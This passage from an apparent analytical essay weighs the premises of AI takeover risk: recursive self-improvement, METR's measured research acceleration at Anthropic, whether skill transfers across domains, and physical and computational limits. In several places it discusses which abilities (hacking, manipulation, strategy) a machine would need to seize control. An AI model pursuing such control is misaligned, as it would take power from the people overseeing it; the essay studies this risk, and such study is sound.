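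Surveys of researchers help less, because AI has changed so much since they were taken. The *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, organized by the main American AI society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a system that can match humans across cognitive tasks. They answered before models could finish week-long software tasks or refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and "current approaches" then involved much less reinforcement learning. In an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can expect human-level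 AI by mid-century and also expect it to need new ideas.

The words "or close successors" make the premise partly true by definition if we count every method that turns out to work as a close successor. A fairer test is to name the methods in advance. The premise would then be right if large neural networks that learn from human data and then from rewards reach superintelligence. It would be wrong if superintelligence takes a different kind of system, though that would give little reassurance to people worried about the danger.

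### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Many people expect AI to find whatever new methods are needed. In the strong version of this view, AI improves AI at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls this the singularity hypothesis, and he mainly objects to the claim that the growth would be sustained. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Similar growth curves have misled people before. A well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

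Thorstad argues that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easier ones have been found. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem regardless of who works on it.

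He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and electricity, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. He also suggests that some algorithms may have little room left for improvement because people have worked on them for so long. The 3-SAT result is a reason not to assume this, since experts had widely thought that no such method existed. But it concerns how running time grows as problems get larger, and doesn't by itself make any AI system faster.

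Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. This argument is weaker than it looks because the result depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Counting optimization power in bits has the same effect, since examining twice as many random plans adds one bit. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, is one candidate. However, computing power and spending have also grown exponentially, and a longer time horizon in software may not mean a proportionate gain in intelligence.

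Thorstad is more persuasive against the arguments on the other side. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed relatively little from an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and far worse at designing computers.

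Bostrom offers more detail, such as what a system might gain by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Thorstad and his opponents agree that improvements become harder to find. They disagree about whether AI would get better at finding them fast enough to compensate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) makes this its central question, which it frames in terms of the return on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose a system designs a better system, which then does the same. Growth accelerates if each improvement makes a larger one possible, but fades if each makes only a smaller one possible, even though every generation is smarter than the last. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold, since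 it grows only if each split atom causes more than one further split on average.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote, turns this into a model. In simplified form, let $E$ be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let $S$ be the software's efficiency, meaning how much work it gets from a given amount of computing. Suppose that

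$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

so that each doubling of total effort produces $r$ doublings of efficiency. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, and effort per month rises in proportion to $S$. Each doubling of efficiency now takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next few go as follows:

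| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is steady |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas become harder to find in every row. Even when $r$ is 2, each doubling of efficiency requires about 41% more effort than the last. Thorstad's figures on drugs and semiconductors show that productivity falls, but that alone doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would occur. An explosion fails only if productivity falls faster than the AI workforce grows.

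Estimates of $r$ are too uncertain to decide the question. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil et al., 2024) gives a range from 0.82 to 2.42 for software that solves a standard class of optimization problems. Progress would slow at the bottom of that range and explode at the top. Nobody knows how well estimates from human research would apply to AI research done by machines.

The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much research is also open to doubt. Copies of one system share its blind spots, so they might all repeat the same mistakes. On the other hand, hiring more people usually means settling for less talented ones, while every copy of an excellent researcher is equally excellent. I find the assumption reasonable for the first several copies but much less so for the millionth.

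*When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to an economy in which research in one sector raises productivity in others. It finds that automating research makes explosive growth more likely by offsetting diminishing returns and by increasing the benefits that sectors pass to one another.

*Rebooting the singularity* also defends a weaker hypothesis, in which AI research brings a period of rapid progress but growth needn't be as extreme or prolonged as Thorstad supposes. The paper argues that this version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying. That seems right for the construction premise, because a system could be far better than humans in nearly all domains well before it reached Thorstad's threshold of exceeding them by several orders of magnitude.

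### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, this debate relied on data from other industries. In November 2026, METR published direct evidence from inside a leading developer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

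The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Internal models matter a lot here. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once and the underlying rate did not change.

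METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but stresses that this is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

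Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more. In the model he uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling that rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His correction matters for the self-improvement claim because chip production and investment limit how fast a company can add compute.

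*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a more alarming conclusion from METR's figures. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute didn't grow any faster, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If each used to contribute half of the progress, algorithmic progress had to triple for the total to double. Cotra also assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour and tripling progress would take nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

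Cotra's estimate also supports Thorstad. If researchers work ten times faster but the models improve only twice as fast, something is holding back most of the gain. In her model, it is the limited supply of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of the problems, both of which Thorstad predicted. But Anthropic sped up, and it would have slowed down if these constraints had outweighed the gains. METR's finding makes it harder to believe that the slowdown has already begun. It is weak evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating through many more doublings, because a year's data is the kind of local evidence that Thorstad criticized Chalmers for using.

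METR also ran a more controlled study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The total benefit of AI is presumably larger, since both groups had an AI model. But this was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, the kind of task where AI ought to help most.

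Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, at roughly double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

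### What would confirm or undermine the premise

We would now learn fairly little about current methods from more proofs of famous conjectures, because we already know that they can produce them. We would learn more if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, or if a model met Epoch AI's standard for employees, without any basic change in how developers build and train it. The internal task lengths that Naam describes would also have to start catching up with the benchmarks. If the benchmark horizon keeps doubling for another two years while those other measures hardly move, despite far more training, the case for a new method will be much stronger.

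To test the self-improvement claim, researchers would need to separate the effect of AI's thinking from the effect of the chips it uses. The best evidence would be a developer's progress continuing to accelerate while its compute for training and experiments grew no faster than before. If its researchers instead reported speed-ups of 20 and then 50 times while its models improved at the same rate, the returns on reinvested thinking would be too low for an explosion. METR could repeat its fixed-task experiment with each new model, preferably on research that can't be scored automatically. Publishing the redacted evidence would also help, though Anthropic says publication could accelerate other developers.

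## Whether ability in one domain carries over to others

By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A machine trying to take control of the future would also have to judge people, plan around opponents and choose which problems to work on. The transfer premise is that systems that excel in some domains will also excel in these others. Without it, success in mathematics and code is not evidence of ability elsewhere.

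Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. The term "cross-domain" restricts which systems count as intelligent, but it doesn't establish that ability in one domain carries over to others. A system that is superb at proofs and poor at strategy counts as less intelligent under this definition, but applying the definition doesn't improve its strategy.

A system can become broadly capable if skill spreads from the domains its developers train it in to other domains, or if they train it in every domain separately. Separate training requires reliable feedback in each domain, which developers have for code but mostly lack for merger negotiations, coups and ten-year research programmes. The risk argument therefore depends on skill spreading, mainly to domains where feedback is poor.

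The chess program that Müller and Cannon discuss has no information about anything beyond its board, whereas language models are trained on text about almost every subject, including politics and war. But a historian can know a great deal about generals without being able to command an army, so we still need evidence of what the models can do.

### What an average hides

Suppose a specialist succeeds at 90% of tasks in mathematics and in programming and 10% in persuasion, while an all-rounder succeeds at 60% in each. The specialist has the higher average, about 63% against 60%, but the all-rounder succeeds six times as often in persuasion.

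The specialist's lead depends on giving the three domains equal weight. If persuasion gets a weight of $w$ and the other two share the rest, the specialist averages $0.9 - 0.8w$, which drops below 0.6 once $w$ exceeds 0.375.

An average may also be the wrong way to combine the scores. Some plans require success in every domain, while others require it in only one. If we treat the scores as independent chances of success, the comparison looks like this:

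| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Chance of succeeding in all three domains | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Chance of succeeding in at least one | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The all-rounder is more than two and a half times as likely to complete a plan that needs all three skills, but the specialist does better if any one of them is enough. The risk argument therefore needs very little transfer if a machine could take control by hacking alone, but a lot if it also had to recruit helpers, run factories and deter armies.

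Real models perform unevenly even within one kind of task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in 11 of them and tied for first in three more, but it trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. Qwen-3.8-Max trailed a third model, Seed-Evolving, at counting.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect this unevenness from AI. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as that capacity across a broad range of goals and environments. There are enormous numbers of both, and no uniquely correct way to sort and weight them. One formula could give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. General ability therefore has many dimensions, and if the correlations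 between them are weak, any single score loses most of the information.

Legg and Hutter's formula does produce a single score, but by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reasoning its weights are only one reasonable choice among many.

They call the usual human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even within a domain it can combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because it doesn't share their evolutionary history or bodily needs.

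Their main example is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people can't see. An experiment that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't detect, which counts against critics' earlier claim that the mislabeling proves the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool humans too, and we don't take this to mean that humans lack general intelligence.

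This model weakens a common argument on each side of the debate. A system that makes a bizarre mistake may still have great ability elsewhere. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a system has broad ability, because any correlation between IQ scores and other skills comes from studies of humans.

If one system beats another in every domain, it ranks higher however the domains are weighted. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would come close to beating humans in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will appear, and expect humans to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. Even if they are right, those advantages are reassuring only if they help in a conflict. Humans might, for example, remain better at counting objects in photographs and still lose control of their governments.

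### Why models' scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians can summarize this pattern with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would reproduce the correlations between scores. If one quantity accounts for most of the differences between models, they call it a common factor. Psychologists use the same method on human test scores to estimate "g", or general intelligence. Epoch AI's capabilities index also reduces many benchmark results to one number for each model.

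A common factor in scores across models isn't evidence that skill transfers between domains within any one model. Suppose models learn mathematics only from mathematical data and law only from legal data, so nothing transfers. A rich developer buys ten times as much of both kinds of data as a poor one, and its model is better at both subjects. Across a hundred developers with different budgets, the two scores would be strongly correlated. But if one developer doubled its model's training in mathematics, the model's legal score wouldn't change. Differences in release date can also produce a correlation without transfer, because newer models usually get more training of every kind.

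Correlations can also miss real transfer. If every developer used the same mathematical training, it might improve every model's legal reasoning by the same amount. The training would then create no differences between the models' scores, so a correlation could not detect its effect.

Models also tend to fail in the same ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, sorted 8,573 failed first attempts from 24 models by cause. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for exactly the same reason. Similar training data and designs could explain this and much of the correlation in scores.

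A common factor also covers only the abilities in the table, and a high score on Epoch AI's index didn't guarantee success at the real work Hong tested.

### Training in some domains and testing in another

To find out whether ability transfers, researchers have to change what a model learns. For example, they can give one of two identical copies extra training in mathematics, then compare the copies in a different domain. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with ethical advice had a similar design but tested whether good behaviour transfers, not ability.

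A commercial release comes closer to the experiment we need. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The share of the improvement that remained without the hacking material was

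$$\frac{81 - 33}{90.5 - 33} = \frac{48}{57.5} \approx 0.83$$

Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from training on other things. But the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of task domains (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The base model had probably already read a lot about hacking. Further training in other domains may have taught it to use this knowledge, which is easier than developing a skill from nothing.

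The percentages may understate the loss, because the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Hacking is close to programming, since a person who is good at finding bugs is already part of the way to exploiting them. The Kimi result is therefore good evidence that skill spreads between neighbouring domains, but weak evidence about whether skill at code spreads to politics.

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to test whether a model can handle something further from its training. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test, although people could solve all the games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with software from OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the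 next. In one run with this software, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn new rules, provided OpenAI hadn't trained it on very similar games. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's own measurement of 63% for the same model without the special software. The gap matters for measuring transfer, because a model can have an ability and still score low because of the software around it.

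The games still leave out much of what makes strategy hard. A player can see the effect of each move immediately, whereas a diplomat may wait years to learn whether a concession was wise. The player also doesn't face a human opponent who may lie about their intentions.

### Coffee mugs and neon signs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy and AI models sometimes get wrong. They started with failures that people had shared on social media and used them to identify 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. In one question, a model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word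 in a neon sign.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Random errors alone would cause some of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

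Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. The second finding is more relevant to transfer, because learning to reason at length made these models far better at mathematics but seems to have done comparatively little for their ability to recognize what is in a picture.

The 73% figure is harder to interpret. It depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, and a test with more text would have produced a lower share. Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions because some model had failed them, so the exam can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The best models made few errors even on these questions.

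Other tests show the same weakness. *TuringSpace* (2026) uses interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out bots. Of 380 failures by three of the strongest models, the researchers attributed 152 to misjudged depth and only 12 to bad planning. When ranking glasses by how much water they held, for example, a model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. The researchers looked for a misread image before they considered other causes, which may favour this result.

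In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, perception accounted for 53% of failures and abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest were failures to infer what a picture implied. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of law books with gaps on the shelf. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts when asked whether two more white books would fit.

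These results count against the claim that excellence in one domain carries over to every other. They weaken the risk argument less, because a machine can read emails, bank records and computer code even if it can't judge depth in a photograph. Poor vision would be a bigger handicap if the machine had to run a factory or a power station with robots.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Research judgement is more relevant to the risk argument than vision is, because a machine with a distant goal would have to choose what to try long before it saw any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

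Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that do well in tests fail in practice. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

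Other researchers agreed with the preferred choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Their strong ability at other tasks had not carried over to matching experienced researchers' preferences.

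The test is small, though, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and even Fable 5's 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. The test also measures agreement with ten researchers who, before discussion, agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They often disagreed because they had different expectations about whether a technique would work, and sometimes because one of them had misread the proposal. Nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

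Some of the errors came from a specific bias rather than generally poor judgement. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more closely, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. A bias of this kind can push a score below the roughly 50% that a model would get by guessing.

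Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. This suggests that general reasoning may help with this sort of judgement, though Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more effort in both versions of the test.

Models do much better at designing research than at choosing what to study. In *TasteVal* (2026), which used eight tasks and 24 human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at designing experiments when everyone had the same help with coding. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

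Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions fairly well but fell far short on concrete approaches. Zhong, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it. But experts who didn't know where the ideas came from judged the AI proposals that matched no later paper less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that the models hadn't anticipated.

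Feedback may explain the difference, since developers can score an experiment's design much sooner than they can score the choice of a question. Technical skill does seem to have brought some judgement, mostly about problems that somebody else has chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar pattern in everyday use, where GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's assessment, and a model that misreads a request may still be good at pursuing a goal it already has.

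### Which domains matter, and which have tests

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that could help a machine take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These cover hacking, self-improvement and part of technological research, but not strategy, manipulation or making money. Other researchers have run experiments on persuasion and strategic games.

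Progress has been uneven even in the domains that have tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way to break in. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke in when tested with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The biology tests may have had less room to show improvement, since the model was already highly capable on them. Still, we can't assume that a leap in hacking brings an equal leap in biology.

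Existing tests also cover a biased sample of the domains that matter. AISI can measure hacking well because a computer can confirm that an intruder got in. Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model to hack, so a high score doesn't require transfer from other domains. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a model could gain political power, and developers lack similar feedback for training. The evidence of ability is therefore often strongest in domains where the risk argument depends least on transfer.

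### An experiment that would settle more

A developer could measure transfer directly with several copies of one base model. One copy would get extra training only in mathematics and code. Another would get the same amount of training in a distant domain, such as negotiation, and a third would get no extra training. The researchers would then test all three at negotiating with volunteers over real money, and calculate

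$$T = \frac{\text{gain in negotiation from training in mathematics and code}}{\text{gain in negotiation from training in negotiation}}$$

If training on mathematics and code added 4 points to the negotiation score and direct training added 20, $T$ would be 0.2. A value near 1 would mean that technical training raised the score almost as much as direct training. The developer would have to keep negotiation material out of the technical training, and should also check how much the base model already knew about negotiation, to avoid the main difficulty with the Kimi result.

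The researchers should repeat the experiment with base models of several sizes and in domains at different distances from code, including hacking, political forecasting and the choice of research proposals. For the last of these, people would carry out both proposals in each pair, so that the score depended on results rather than on the opinions of ten researchers. If $T$ for the distant domains rose steadily with model size, the transfer premise would have much better support. If $T$ for those domains stayed near zero while $T$ for hacking remained high, developers would probably have to train strategy and persuasion directly, using feedback that they mostly don't yet have.

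## Whether more thinking overcomes physical limits and slow experiments

A machine that was good at strategy and persuasion as well as mathematics would still have to deal with weather, living cells and concrete that takes time to set. The returns premise is that more thinking keeps producing much more control over outcomes despite such obstacles. At least four things limit what thinking can achieve: some systems are unpredictable, some calculations take too long, some questions need data that nobody has, and experiments and construction take time. We can't work out how tight these limits are from the definition of intelligence, as the example of the two locks showed.

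### Unpredictable systems

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sorts tasks by how much room they leave above human skill. Noughts and crosses leaves none, since almost every child learns to force a draw. Chess leaves plenty of room, and the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it comes back.

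The reason is chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast they grow on a simplified table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, $L$, are 5 cm.

Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance $d$. Two paths that far apart hit the curved disk at points where its surface faces slightly different ways, by an angle of at least $d/R$. Reflection doubles the difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least $2L/R$ times as far apart as before, which here is five times. After $N$ bounces, the error is

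$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0 = 5^N d_0$$

If the error starts at the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the next disk in the centre could miss it. Measuring more finely wouldn't help much, because in quantum mechanics a more exact position means a less exact velocity. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, however good its simulation.

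We can also use the formula to calculate the benefit of better instruments. A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre gives a usable forecast for three bounces, and one a million times more precise extends that to 11. A superintelligence with the second camera could forecast many more bounces than we can, but each further bounce would require another fivefold improvement in precision, and precision cannot be improved indefinitely.

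Some systems may be harder to predict than pinball. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in certain fluids, reducing the initial error can't extend the forecast range beyond some limit. As a made-up example, suppose an error takes a day to spread from swirls of air 50 km wide to swirls 100 km wide, half a day to spread from 25 km to 50 km, a quarter of a day from 12.5 km to 25 km, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the error reaches 100 km within two days, however small the swirl it started in.

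Some writers argue from such limits that extra intelligence of any kind brings little benefit past a certain point, because looking further ahead means evaluating exponentially more possibilities. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes this argument and accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that humans may be far from them. In pinball, for instance, predicting 11 bounces ahead is a large improvement on predicting three.

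### Control without prediction

A more fundamental reply is that control may need much less than prediction. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players don't try to follow the ball through the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flipper. A commenter on a forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought control usually works this way, because sensible people avoid situations where they would have to perform like a genius.

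Pushing on a chaotic system can also bring it under control. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which can swing unpredictably. A fast enough vibration forces it to stand upright. A pinball player could also control the ball if they could nudge it after every bounce. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error at the next disk would be roughly half a millimetre, and the player could correct it before it grew.

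These tricks depend on physical access. Somebody has to attach a motor to the pendulum, and the pinball player has to keep watching and nudging. A machine with excellent weather data but no way to move large amounts of air could prepare for a storm but not steer it. So after this reply, the question becomes what a machine can reach and how often it can intervene, rather than how well it can think.

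The same post objects to the argument from chaos that if unpredictable systems made long-range planning impossible, they would rule out human achievements as well. A critic therefore has to claim that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularity in the world, and according to the post, there is no principled reason to believe that. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible. But the returns premise requires that a great deal of useful regularity remains and that more thinking would find it quickly, and the post's answer gives no positive reason to believe either.

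### Hard computations

A second argument for limits comes from computer science. Suppose a problem with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps to solve. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If controlling the world required solving problems like this, even enormous increases in computing power would bring small gains.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of problems that have such methods, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved efficiently. 3-SAT would be one of them, because a polynomial-time method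 for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

Nobody has proved this. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, a 2026 post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reprints a two-year-old draft about why people believed in such limits. One reason was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed, described in the draft as "not mathematical evidence". A more compelling reason, according to the draft, was that an efficient method for 3-SAT would make so many other problems easy. The draft identifies no comparable reason to believe in the limits for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, or for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. For those two problems, the main evidence was that people had tried to find fast methods and failed.

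In October 2026, AI systems undermined that sort of evidence. An Anthropic model found methods for both of these problems that beat records which had stood for generations, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, relates. Later that month came the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis stated that there is some constant $c$ above zero for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's new method as

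$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The $O$ hides a constant, but the fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The exponent therefore eventually drops below $cn$ for any fixed $c$, which is enough to make the hypothesis false.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms in base 2 and ignore the hidden constant, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only at $2^{256}$ variables, or about $10^{77}$. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the actual method is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem large enough for the method to save work, because that number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

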